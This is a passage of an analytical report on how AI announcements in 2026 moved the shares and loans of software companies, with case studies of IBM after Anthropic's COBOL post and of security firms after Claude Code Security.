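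Short selling intensified during the crash. Between 30 January and 5 February, Goldman Sachs' hedge-fund clients sold short about twice as much as they bought, according to *AI Fear Trade?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Bets against individual companies reached their highest level since 2016. By then short sellers had made $24 billion on software stocks that year, while the industry had lost about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026).

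Judging by these figures, short sellers seem to have made the fall steeper without being its main cause. Their extra selling since the summer was worth about 0.6% of the industry's market value, which is small compared with a fall of more than a quarter. Short selling also doesn't show that prices were wrong. CNBC's hedge-fund sources said they were focusing on companies whose basic automation services AI could easily copy, so they were betting that those companies would lose cash flows.

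Forced and automatic selling has less to do with a company's prospects. A fund that has borrowed money may have to sell after a loss, whatever it thinks the shares are worth. Investors who trade a whole basket of software shares sell the strong companies along with the weak. Dubach cites a JPMorgan analyst, Murphy, who saw several kinds of such selling, and notes that the IGV fund had its busiest day of trading in 25 years. Troy Rohrbaugh, co-head of JPMorgan's commercial and investment bank, said in March that investors were in a "sell first, figure it out later mode" (Bloomberg, *JPMorgan’s Rohrbaugh Says Stock Market’s in ‘Sell First’ Mode*, 2026).

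This kind of selling can explain why prices fell so fast in the first week of February, but it is a poor explanation for why they were still low in April. Once funds have sold what they must, other investors can buy the shares cheaply, and prices should recover within days or weeks. Software shares recovered somewhat after 23 February, but they reached a new low nine weeks after the worst of the selling.

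### What lenders thought

Loans are a useful comparison because lenders do not share in a company's growth. A lender who receives interest and is repaid in 2029 has no reason to care whether the borrower shrinks after 2036. If loan prices fall, lenders are either worried about the next few years or demanding a higher return.

*Quantifying Software Risk in CLOs* (Li, Weng and Lu, 2026) finds that loans to software companies lost over 7 cents on the dollar between early January and the end of February, while the overall loan market lost about 2. CLOs, or collateralised loan obligations, are funds that buy company loans with investors' money. Struta reported that the median price buyers offered for a software loan then fell from 92.2 cents on the dollar in February to 86 in mid-March.

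Li and colleagues sorted 633 borrowers into three groups by how easily AI could replace what they sell. They used a credit model to convert each group's loan prices into the share of borrowers that lenders expected to default over the life of the loans. They subtracted the whole market's increase in that share from each group's increase and compared the result with their estimates of how earlier technological changes had affected similar companies.

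| Borrowers | Fall in loan price (cents) | Implied defaults, early January | Implied defaults, end of February | Increase beyond the market's | Historical increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to replace | 6.8 | 11% | 13% | 8% | 0% |
| In between | 6.3 | 9% | 13% | 34% | 20% |
| Easy to replace | 11.2 | 12% | 21% | 59% | 60% |

The last two columns are proportional increases, so a rise from 9% to 13% counts as 44%, or 34% after subtracting the market's 10%. These figures suggest that lenders were roughly right about the easily replaced companies and too pessimistic about the rest, which had borrowed about 90% of the money. Li and colleagues do not show how they calculated the historical benchmarks, and they classified the borrowers after prices had fallen. Even so, the pattern supports both sides of the argument, because lenders singled out the most exposed companies but also marked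 down companies that AI was unlikely to replace.

The implied increase in defaults was small for most borrowers. In the middle group, the largest, it was four more defaults per hundred companies, far less than a 47% chance of earning nothing after year ten. The share and loan markets are consistent with each other if investors expected most software companies to survive the next few years but were much less sure about later years. Actual defaults were still rare. In February, 0.25% of software loans were in default, compared with 0.37% of other loans.

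About 45% of the software loans in CLOs are due in 2028 and 2029. Borrowers usually repay an old loan by taking out a new one, so a company could fail when its loan came due if lenders doubted its prospects, even if its revenue had not yet fallen. Lenders therefore have a reason to react to a distant threat before profits fall.

Loan prices also fell for reasons unrelated to AI. Struta reports that private-equity firms bought many software companies at high prices in 2021 and 2022, when debt was cheap and lending standards were loose. Higher interest rates and slower growth had been hurting those companies for years. Creditflux (2026) reports that CLO managers also pushed prices down by selling software loans to reduce their exposure. Most of the borrowers are heavily indebted companies, very different from Microsoft or Salesforce.

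Lenders, as well as people who trade shares, saw AI as a threat to software companies. Together with the small role of interest rates before April, the loan prices make it likely that investors had become more pessimistic about software's distant future or wanted a higher return for bearing its risk. Investors also marked down companies that AI was unlikely to replace, which suggests that some of the fall was an overreaction, but these data cannot show how much.

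### Why forecasts are an imperfect guide

Analysts and investors may have disagreed. Fortune (2026) reported in May, for example, that Goldman Sachs' strategists expected technology companies to contribute $92 to the S&P 500's profit per share in 2026, while the consensus forecasts for individual companies added up to $106.

Forecasts and share prices also measure different things. An analyst may publish the profits expected if a company does well, but an investor also has to allow for the chance that it fails. If failure becomes more likely, the share price can drop while the published forecast stays the same, even if the analyst and the investor agree about the company's prospects.

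Analysts also rely on what managers tell them, so they may not lower their forecasts until a company lowers its own. On 10 February the financial-data company S&P Global forecast a profit of $19.40–19.65 per share for 2026, about 2% below what analysts had expected. Its shares fell 18% before the market opened, according to Reuters. They had already fallen 15% since the start of the year, so investors had become more pessimistic before the company gave analysts a reason to lower their forecasts. But a 2% shortfall in one year's profit is far too small to explain either fall.

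Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy, economists at the University of Chicago, measured how much of a share's movement profit forecasts can explain in more normal conditions. They studied the days when companies publish their results, which is when investors learn the most about profits. Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves* reports that the earnings surprise, the difference between a company's reported profit and the consensus forecast, explained only about 5% of the variation in same-day share price moves. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22.

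Koijen and Levy (2026), in *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, then gave leading language models the transcripts of companies' calls with investors and asked them to predict how the shares would move. The models made predictions for nearly 2,000 earnings announcements in late 2025 as they happened, so the outcomes could not have been in their training data. The models' predictions and the earnings surprise together explained 11–16% of the variation in share price moves. When the models could also write rules for themselves based on their past mistakes, the best result rose to 17–19%, which Koijen rounds to 20%.

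One set of instructions that the models wrote is based on the assumption that investors already expect good news. Record profits and 20% growth count as neutral because they usually only meet the expectations already in the share price. This helps explain why share prices kept falling in early 2026 even though nearly every large software company beat its profit forecast.

If earnings surprises explain only a fifth of share price movement even on results days, unchanged forecasts are weak evidence that investors were wrong to sell. The rest of the movement may be rational, since investors also react to news from competitors and hints about later years. But Koijen and Levy studied single companies over one day, while the software slump affected a whole industry for months. Delao and Myers found that S&P 500 prices followed short-term forecasts much more closely over longer periods.

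## IBM's fall after Anthropic's COBOL announcement

On 23 February 2026 IBM's shares fell 13%, their steepest one-day fall since October 2000. Anthropic had posted an article on how its coding tool could help companies update programs written in COBOL, a programming language designed in 1959. IBM published no results and changed no forecast that day. IBM discloses enough about its business for readers to compare the dollar fall in its market value with the profits that cheaper updating might take away.

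### Why banks still run on COBOL

VentureBeat quotes an estimate that banks, insurers and governments run about 250 billion lines of COBOL. Much of it runs on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions without interruption. IBM makes most mainframes. Most of the programmers who wrote the code have retired, and their successors have changed it for decades without keeping full records.

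A bank that wants to leave its mainframe has to work out what its programs do, rewrite them, move its data and prove that the new system gives the same results, all without interrupting payments. SoftwareReviews' *The Mainframe Is the Story at IBM Think 2026* adds that regulation makes this harder. Steve McDowell, an analyst at NAND Research, told VentureBeat that companies choose mainframes for their reliability and computing power, not because their programs are in COBOL. A bank could therefore translate all its code and still keep its mainframe.

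Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) describes how its tool, Claude Code, would read a whole COBOL program, trace how data passes between the parts, write the missing documentation and suggest which parts are safe to move. The tool would then translate one part at a time, with the old and new versions running side by side. Human engineers would decide the order of the work and whether the tests are good enough. Anthropic said the process would take "quarters instead of years".

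Little in Anthropic's announcement was new. The Stack pointed out that the post announced no new technology or service and contained no case studies. Anthropic had already promised results in "weeks, not years" in *Transform Legacy Systems into Strategic Assets* (2025), an online event held with the consultancy Deloitte the previous November. IBM had been selling its own AI tool for converting COBOL since 2023, and Amazon and Google had competing services.

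Analysts disagreed with Anthropic about what makes these projects expensive. Matt Brasier of Gartner said that the technical problem had been solved for some time, and that companies kept their old systems because modernising cost a lot and earned them little. This counts against Anthropic's argument only if AI leaves most of the cost in place. Suppose AI cuts the cost of understanding and translating the code by 80%. If that work is 60% of a project, the total cost falls by 48%, but if it is 20%, the total falls by only 16%. Anthropic and IBM both have a commercial interest in how large that share is. Anthropic says that exploration and analysis take up most of the effort. Steven Tomasco, a spokesman for IBM, called translation "the easy part" and said the real work lay in redesigning the data and replacing the systems around the code.

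### What IBM stood to lose

IBM's shares fell $33.78 to close at $223.38, according to Briefing.com's *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026). IBM had about 938 million shares outstanding, so it lost $32 billion of its $241 billion market value. VentureBeat's figure of $40 billion for the loss is too high.

IBM does not report how much it earns from COBOL. The table, based on IBM's *Revenue Recognition*, shows the businesses that cheaper modernisation could hurt.

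| Business | Revenue in 2025 ($bn) | Share of IBM's total |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction Processing, mostly mainframe software | 8.6 | 13% |
| Mainframes (estimate) | 5.3 | 8% |
| Consulting, of all kinds | 21.1 | 31% |
| All of IBM | 67.5 | 100% |

The mainframe figure is an estimate because IBM reports mainframe revenue together with revenue from other servers and storage. IBM said mainframe sales grew 48% in 2025. If sales of the other servers and storage did not grow, mainframes brought in about $5.3 billion.

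At the average profit margins of IBM's software and hardware businesses, the revenue in the first two rows would produce about $3.7 billion a year in pre-tax profit. The actual figure is probably higher, because IBM told investors in January that Transaction Processing was "a tremendous source of profitability". If that software had a 60% margin, the total would be about $6.2 billion. After tax, mainframes might earn IBM between $3 billion and $5 billion a year.

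IBM generated $14.7 billion of free cash flow in 2025, the cash left after running the business and investing in it. A 13% fall in the share price corresponds to a permanent loss of 13% of that cash, or $1.9 billion a year, starting immediately. To justify the fall, investors had to expect IBM to lose 37% to 62% of its mainframe earnings, or see a 37% to 62% chance that it would lose them all. If the loss began only after five years, which is more realistic for a bank's core systems, it would have to be about a third larger.

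Some of the fall had nothing to do with COBOL. The S&P 500 lost 1.0% that day and Microsoft lost 3.2%. Deducting Microsoft's loss leaves a fall of ten percentage points, which would be justified only if IBM lost roughly 30% to 50% of its mainframe earnings. Anthropic's post contained no case studies, so it is weak evidence for a loss that large. IBM's shares had also been falling before the post. *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) put the loss for February at 27%, which implies a drop of about 16% earlier in the month.

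Anthropic said its tool could most directly replace consultants who map old systems. But at the 11.4% margin of early 2026, IBM's whole consulting business earns about $2 billion a year after tax. Nearly all of that profit would have to disappear for consulting alone to explain the fall in IBM's shares, and modernising old code is only one of the services the business sells.

### Companies that sell old systems and companies that use them

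The 31-company event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* tested whether investors distinguished between vendors that sell services for old computer systems and financial companies that use those systems. The eight vendors included IBM, Accenture and Oracle, and the sixteen users included JPMorgan, American Express and the insurer MetLife. The seven benchmark companies were Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake.

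Each company also received an exposure score based on how often certain terms appeared in its regulatory filings. Each mention of a term such as "COBOL" or "mainframe" had a weight of 3 to 4, "cloud migration" and similar terms 2 to 3, and "core banking" and similar terms 1.5 to 2.5. A filing with five mentions of mainframes at a weight of 3 and ten of cloud migration at a weight of 2 would score 35. The score measures how much a company writes about old systems, but not whether it would gain or lose if those systems became cheaper to replace.

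The event window ran from 23 to 25 February, centred on the day after IBM's fall. Over those three days, the average cumulative abnormal return was −6.4% for the vendors and −2.6% for the users. The study also reports the last two days separately, so the abnormal return on 23 February can be found by subtraction.

| Group | 23–25 February | 24–25 February | 23 February alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors | −6.4% | −0.9% | −5.5% |
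| Users | −2.6% | +0.3% | −2.9% |

The vendors' low returns were not due to IBM alone. Even if IBM's abnormal return over the window was as low as −13%, the other seven vendors had an average abnormal loss of more than 5%. In a regression on all 31 companies, being a vendor was associated with a return 2.6 percentage points lower, though the estimate is only borderline statistically significant. The exposure score had no clear effect, so the companies that wrote most about old systems did not reliably fall most.

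The result for users is harder to understand, because a bank should save money if AI makes its old systems cheaper to replace. It might lose some of that advantage if newcomers can also build banking systems more easily, or if competition forces it to pass the savings on to customers. But it is hard to see why investors would have decided within a day that cheaper software was bad for banks.

### A benchmark that reacts to the same news

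The benchmark is one possible cause, because an abnormal return is reliable only if the news does not also move the benchmark. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), economists at the consultancy Brattle Group, show in their note *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that this error can overstate or understate a share's reaction. When Intel announced manufacturing delays in July 2020, its competitor AMD rose, so an index that included AMD would have made Intel's loss look worse than it was. When American regulators approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, Eli Lilly rose too because it was developing a similar one. An index that included Lilly would have hidden part of Biogen's gain.

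Software shares rebounded on 24 February after Anthropic announced its partnerships, so the benchmark may have made banks look worse. Suppose a bank's shares usually move half as much as the benchmark, a β of 0.5 with no drift:

| | Benchmark | Bank's share | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software shares rebound | +4% | 0% | +2% | −2% |
| Software shares fall on AI news | −4% | −5% | −2% | −3% |
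| The same fall, with an unaffected benchmark | 0% | −5% | 0% | −5% |

In the first row, the bank appears to have lost 2% even though nothing happened to it. Every company with a positive β would look worse in the same way.

The study's figures show that this is not why the users appeared to lose. They slightly outperformed on the two days that include the rebound, and their whole loss came on 23 February, when the benchmark was falling. Amazon lost 2.3% that day, Microsoft 3.2% and Salesforce 5.1%, so the second row of the example is closer to what happened. The benchmark probably hid part of the loss for companies whose shares normally move with software.

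Trading volumes also suggest that the announcement affected the seven benchmark companies. Their abnormal volume was almost as high as the vendors' and nearly twice the users'. Johannesson and colleagues recommend repeating such a study without the affected companies, with a different index, with only a broad market index, or with intraday prices. For the users, a comparison with financial companies that have modern systems would be more informative, because if both groups fell equally, COBOL was not the reason.

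### The Citrini essay

Shares in many of the users had another reason to fall that day. On Sunday 22 February, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, had published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay presented as a memo written in June 2028. According to Fortune (2026), the essay describes a world in which AI has displaced office workers on a large scale and the S&P 500 has lost 38%. Invezz reported that Citrini called it a scenario rather than a prediction.

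The essay made arguments about particular companies but contained no product news. According to Asianet Newsable, it described AI agents that order food for people by comparing every service on price. Citrini thought that a company like DoorDash is protected largely by customers' habit of reordering from a favourite app, a habit such an agent would not have. Citrini also argued that a competent developer could build a rival service in weeks and pass 90% to 95% of the delivery fee on to the drivers.

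On Monday DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone fell by at least 6%, and Uber, Visa, Mastercard and Capital One by at least 4%. Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?* says the essay named all of them, and blames it for erasing $300 billion of market value. American Express and Capital One, which lost 7.2% and 8.8%, are among the sixteen users in the event study. Together they account for one percentage point of the group's average loss before adjusting for the benchmark. Briefing.com linked their falls to fears that AI would make well-paid people spend less, which is unrelated to the cost of replacing a bank's computers.

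The essay cannot explain all of the $300 billion loss. President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10% to 15% that weekend, and *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) lists this first among the causes of Monday's fall. Shares in clothing companies that depend on foreign factories fell 3% to 6%, and shares in casino and travel companies fell about 7%. The tariffs may also have caused some of the worry about consumer spending that hurt DoorDash and American Express.

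In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. The comparison is a little unfair to investors, because many of Welles's listeners thought they were hearing news, while Citrini's readers could see that the memo was written as if from the future. They may have sold because the argument persuaded them, or because they expected other readers to sell.

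If the essay did cause some of the falls, a share price can drop without anyone learning a new fact about the company. Everything Citrini used to argue that agents might bypass DoorDash was already public. If the market had fully considered that information, the essay should not have moved prices. The size of a price move is therefore a poor measure of how much new information an announcement contains. This also applies to Anthropic's COBOL post, which repeated public claims too.

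The lower prices may still have been right. As with DeepSeek in January 2025, investors may have overlooked a real risk, in which case the earlier, higher prices were the mistake. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, using current economic data to argue that the scenario was implausible. But those data provide little evidence about a crisis that the scenario places in 2028.

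Comparing the companies that Citrini named with similar ones that it did not could help show whether investors were responding to its analysis or to the attention it drew to those companies. If agents threaten every delivery app equally but only the named ones fell, investors were reacting to the companies being mentioned. The comparison would be imperfect, because a writer looking for examples picks the companies whose weaknesses are easiest to describe.

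### IBM after February

IBM's shares recovered within months. They traded at $285 on 5 June, according to MarketBeat, 11% above their price before Anthropic's COBOL post, and had reached $332 in between. Someone who sold on 23 February because of the post would have got a higher price by waiting.

The recovery is weak evidence that the fall was a mistake, because IBM gave investors other reasons to buy. IBM (2026) reported in April that mainframe sales grew by about half in the first quarter. In May it announced plans with the US Department of Commerce for a factory to make wafers for quantum computers, which could raise the share price whatever happens to COBOL.

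The next results were worse. The table shows revenue growth from a year earlier, excluding currency movements.

| Business | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | +61% | +48% | −42% |
| Transaction Processing | +4% | +2% | −9% |
| All software | +11% | +8% | +5% |
| Consulting | +1% | +1% | +1% |

The sharp fall in mainframe sales fits IBM's product cycle. Sales jump when customers replace their machines and drop back afterwards, and IBM had launched a new model, the z17, in June 2025. In January, before Anthropic's post, IBM told investors to expect a drop after the first quarter. Mainframe sales in 2025 were the best in about two decades, and the banks that bought a z17 that year were unlikely to be planning to leave the mainframe soon.

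Transaction Processing is more troubling for IBM. Management had expected the record number of new machines to increase sales of the software that runs on them, but mainframe software sales shrank. Management had also forecast 10% growth for software as a whole. In July, IBM (2026) cut its forecast for company-wide revenue growth from more than 5% to between 4% and 5%. In the announcement, finance chief James Kavanaugh mentioned "revenue headwinds late in the second quarter" but did not say what caused them.

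Customers who read Anthropic's post in February could hardly have moved their core systems by June, since Anthropic itself said the work takes several quarters. They could have delayed buying software while they considered their options, but one weak quarter is not enough to establish whether they did. IBM still expected its free cash flow to grow by about $1 billion in 2026. Each half-point cut from expected growth lowered expected revenue by at most a few hundred million dollars, a tiny amount compared with the $32 billion fall in IBM's market value in February.

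Consulting, where AI should replace people soonest, held up better. Its revenue was still growing slowly in the second quarter, and its profit was 15% higher than a year earlier. IBM was also using AI to cut its own costs, even if cheaper programming also makes it easier for customers to leave. More than 20,000 of its employees used an in-house programming tool that draws partly on Claude, and they reported average productivity gains of 45%.

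In August, the Fortune commentary *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) counted IBM among the companies that investors had "wrongly punished" and that AI would help. The consulting results fit that view, but the decline in mainframe software does not. Banks planning to leave the mainframe would first run their new systems alongside it, and IBM would keep collecting its fees until they switched it off.

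## Security software companies: early falls and later gains

At 1 p.m. New York time on Friday 20 February 2026, Anthropic announced a tool that scans software for security flaws. Shares in security companies began to fall within minutes. By the evening of 24 February, shares in CrowdStrike, one of the largest, had fallen nearly 17%, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Nine months later they cost more than twice as much as before the announcement, and security companies reported that AI had increased demand for their products.

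### What the tool does

The tool, Claude Code Security, reads a program's source code, ideally before the program goes into use. Older scanners, called static analysis tools, compare code with a list of known flaws. They catch a password left in the code but often miss a mistake in the logic that decides who may see which data. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Claude instead traces how data moves through the program, then tries to disprove each of its findings before showing them to a person. Developers must approve every fix. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find over 500 flaws in open-source software.

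At first only some business customers and open-source developers could try Claude Code Security. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar tool, Aardvark, about four months earlier.

Most listed security companies sell something else. Otto (2026) explains in *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* that CrowdStrike's software monitors activity on devices, while Zscaler's controls what users and programs can connect to. Okta manages logins. A customer with perfect code would still need all three, because perfect code does not stop a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

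*AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the tool mainly threatens other code scanners, such as those of Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. All four companies are private. JFrog, which helps companies manage and check software before release, was one of the few listed companies whose business was close to what the tool is used for.

### The falls of February

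The table's figures come from CSIS, Benzinga, SiliconANGLE, B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) and Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). B2B News gives slightly smaller losses than CSIS for some companies on 23 February, and the table uses the CSIS figures.

| Company | Main business | 20 February | 23 February | Announcement to 24 February |
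|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Managing software before release | −25% | | |
| Okta | Logins | −9% | −6% | −13% |
| Cloudflare | Protecting websites | −8% | −9% | |
| CrowdStrike | Watching devices | −8% | −11% | −17% |
| SentinelOne | Watching devices | | −5% | −6% |
| Zscaler | Controlling network access | | −11% | −11% |
| Tenable | Finding weaknesses in computer systems | | −12% | |
| Fortinet | Network security | | −6% | |
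| Palo Alto Networks | Network and cloud security | | −3% | −9% |

JFrog's loss suggests that investors had some idea of what the tool did. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* called it the clearest signal in a reaction that was both accurate and overreaching. The other companies' losses are hard to explain by their exposure to the tool. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne compete directly in protecting devices, yet CrowdStrike lost almost three times as much. Okta fell further than CrowdStrike on the first day, though Okta manages logins, which a code scanner doesn't do. Barclays' analyst said the sell-off "seems incongruent" and saw no competition from the tool for any company the bank covered.

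The timing is clearer than for DeepSeek R1 or the legal plugin, because the shares fell right after the announcement and the market closed three hours later. The losses on Monday 23 February are harder to attribute to Anthropic's tool, because investors were also reacting to the Citrini essay and the new American tariffs. Security shares had also been weak before the announcement. Slashdot's *Cyber Stocks Slide As Anthropic Unveils 'Claude Code Security'* (2026) reports that the Global X Cybersecurity fund fell as much as 3.8% on 20 February, taking its loss for the year to 14%, so it had already lost about 11% before that day.

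### Good news and bad news in one week

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, did much more than scan a customer's own code. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg and, without human help, combined four flaws into a working attack on a web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find ways into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning, according to Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code*.

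CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the organisations that got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and analysts at Oppenheimer and JPMorgan took this as a sign that security companies would stay central as businesses adopted AI. By Thursday of the same week, shares in both companies were falling sharply, along with those of Zscaler, SailPoint and Fortinet. An analyst's downgrade also contributed to Zscaler's fall. *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026) describes both the analysts' response and the falls in share prices.

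Investors had learned little about Mythos between the early falls and the later gains, so at least one of the reactions was probably mistaken. But they had good reason to be unsure, because a model that finds flaws cheaply could replace some of what security companies sell and could also give criminals a reason to attack the companies' customers more often.

### Why AI can raise spending on security

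Anthropic had already given a reason to expect higher demand for security software in its February announcement, when it warned that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses "faster than ever". A scanner only protects a company once someone has fixed what it finds. Suppose a bank learns of 100 flaws a month in the software it runs and can fix 120, so its backlog shrinks by 20 a month. If AI raises the number of flaws found to 300, the backlog grows by 180 a month, and attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws. Until the bank has fixed them, it depends on software that detects intruders or limits where they can go. Finding flaws and detecting intruders are then complements, as more of one increases demand for the other.

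Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, described much the same situation in November. In MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026), Arora said that so many new vulnerabilities appeared every day that companies could not patch them all and were in "a mad rush" to plug the holes. CyberScoop, which published Otto's report, also described a China-backed group that used an AI security-testing tool to break into 140 sensitive targets in 11 days. Defences still seem to matter against such tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Security to give defenders the same AI edge* reports that a British government review found that Mythos was strong at attacking networks, but mostly weak, unprotected ones.

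Customers' own AI agents also create demand for security software, because customers need to control what the agents can access. CrowdStrike's product for this passed $100 million in yearly subscriptions within its first year, according to 24/7 Wall St. That is under 2% of the company's total subscriptions, so the product accounts for little of the growth so far.

The AI developers also became suppliers to the security companies. SecurityWeek reported that when Anthropic turned its scanner into a product called Claude Security, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne were building Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model into their own software.

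### What the companies sold

Security companies have an interest in saying that attacks are getting worse, so their sales are better evidence than their warnings. CrowdStrike reports annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Net new recurring revenue is how much this total grows in a period, after cancellations. The company's forecast for how much net new recurring revenue would grow in fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027, rose throughout the year.

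| Quarter ended | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Forecast growth in net new recurring revenue, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.23bn | 22% | 20% |
| April 2026 | $1.39bn | 26% | 27.7% |
| July 2026 | $1.47bn | 26% | 34.4% |
| October 2026 | $1.58bn | 28% | 45% |

The April figures come from CrowdStrike (2026). Its chief executive, George Kurtz, called that quarter "the Mythos moment". The July revenue comes from Pawar's *CrowdStrike Q2 FY2027 Earnings* (2026). The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarises a company filing. In the latest quarter, net new recurring revenue was 58% higher than a year earlier.

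AI-assisted attacks are probably not the whole explanation. In December 2025, before Anthropic released its scanner, CrowdStrike already expected net new recurring revenue to grow by at least 50% in the second half of fiscal 2026. Part of that growth may have been a recovery from July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers. But the forecast for fiscal 2027 later more than doubled, which is hard to explain by an accident two years earlier.

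Palo Alto Networks also did well. secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026) shows adjusted operating profit rising from $746 million to $1.1 billion in the quarter to October. Adjusted profit per share rose more slowly, by 13% from $0.93 to $1.05, because the company had nearly a fifth more shares than a year earlier.

### Was the first fall a mistake?

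CSIS argues that investors confused checking code with the rest of the security business, and cites the rebound in the following days as evidence that they overreacted. The rebound is weak evidence, since security shares fell sharply again in April. Sales are stronger evidence. Investors lowered CrowdStrike's share price because AI might reduce its revenue, but its revenue growth then sped up.

Investors who sold in February could not have known how quickly attacks would increase, or that Anthropic would work with security companies rather than try to replace them. If they saw a one-in-four chance that AI developers would destroy two thirds of CrowdStrike's value, that risk alone justified a fall of about 17%.

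But that calculation leaves out any chance that AI would help these companies. CrowdStrike's shares went on to gain about 117% from their price before the announcement. If investors had seen a one-in-seven chance of such a gain, it would have cancelled out the feared loss, and the shares should not have fallen. One in seven does not seem high, given the announcement's prediction of faster attacks. For CrowdStrike and the other companies that catch intruders, investors therefore seem to have mistaken a benefit for a harm, or at least to have considered only the possible harm. Their judgement of JFrog is easier to defend, because a better code scanner could take business directly from JFrog.

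Investors had not always regarded AI as bad for the industry. In *Stock Reactions to Cybersecurity Product Introductions*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 14 products that listed American companies launched between 2021 and 2024. On average, the launching company's shares fell slightly, but they did better if the product used AI. The sample is very small, and a company launching its own AI product is different from an outsider launching one.

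### Is the later gain backed by profits?

The share prices of CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks all more than doubled between the start of 2026 and 6 October (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*), but profit forecasts rose far less.

CrowdStrike split each share into four in July, so earlier prices must be divided by four to compare them with current ones. Fintool's *Anthropic Unleashes AI Security Tool, Cyber Stocks Crater Up to 7%* (2026) gives a price of $401 after a 5% fall, which implies about $106 before the announcement in today's shares. The terms of the Zscaler purchase in Inquisitr's *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler in about $43.9 billion stock deal* (2026) imply a CrowdStrike share price of about $229 on 20 November. In June, CrowdStrike forecast an adjusted profit of $1.22–1.24 per share for fiscal 2027. The share price rose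 from about 86 times that forecast to about 187 times. If profit beats the forecast by a tenth, the November price is still about 170 times profit.

The better subscription forecast also made little difference to the company's size in the short run. Raising the growth of net new recurring revenue from 20% to 45% adds only about 4% to total recurring revenue by January 2027. If the faster growth lasted for five years, recurring revenue would end up about 60% higher than on the old path. The share price gain, like the earlier fall, therefore depends mainly on years that analysts do not forecast in detail.

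24/7 Wall St. put CrowdStrike's market value at about $235 billion in November. Its free cash flow in the latest quarter was $474 million, or $1.9 billion at a yearly rate. Under the cash-flow formula, if investors require 9% a year and expect 3% growth after year ten, free cash flow has to grow by about 29% a year for a decade to justify that value. This is possible, since it grew by 60% in the past year, but few companies sustain 29% growth for ten years.

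Free cash flow also makes CrowdStrike look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. In the quarter to April, that pay and the related taxes came to $318 million, more than the adjusted profit of $283 million. Under standard accounting rules, the company earned only $25 million in the quarter to October.

Palo Alto Networks is less extreme. In the weeks before its November results, its shares traded at an average of about 79 times the profit it forecast for the year to July 2027. On 18 November it raised that forecast by about 2.5%, and the shares jumped 9% after the market closed. The new forecast was about 10 cents per share above what analysts had expected, but the company had already earned 8 of those cents in the quarter it was reporting. It raised its sales forecast by more than the latest quarter's sales had beaten expectations, so demand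 was strong but was adding little to profit. AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026) notes that the operating margin under standard accounting had dropped to about 3%.

Share prices had also begun to slip. Palo Alto Networks was still up 86% for the year, but almost 21% below its October peak. CrowdStrike fell 7.8% before the market opened on 23 November, according to The Bull's *CrowdStrike Shares Down Big On Zscaler Acquisition* (2026), although it had just beaten profit forecasts by 9%. It had announced the Zscaler purchase at the same time, so the fall does not show how investors judged the results.

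That purchase shows how a high share price can produce cash flow. CrowdStrike is paying entirely in its own shares, and its finance chief expects the deal to increase free cash flow per share as soon as it closes. The more investors pay for each dollar of CrowdStrike's cash flow, the fewer shares it has to issue to buy Zscaler's cash flow. If CrowdStrike's shares are overpriced, Zscaler's shareholders bear part of the cost.

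### The companies that did not double

CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, like Chegg, are examples chosen with hindsight. Okta and Cloudflare lost at least as much as CrowdStrike on 20 February, but Sunil does not name them among the companies that doubled. Zscaler agreed to sell itself at a 34% premium, which implies that its shares had been trading at about $194. Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck have the products that overlap most with Anthropic's scanner, but they have no listed shares, so the rise in security shares does not show whether AI is taking their customers.

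## The recovery of summer 2026 and the falls of the autumn

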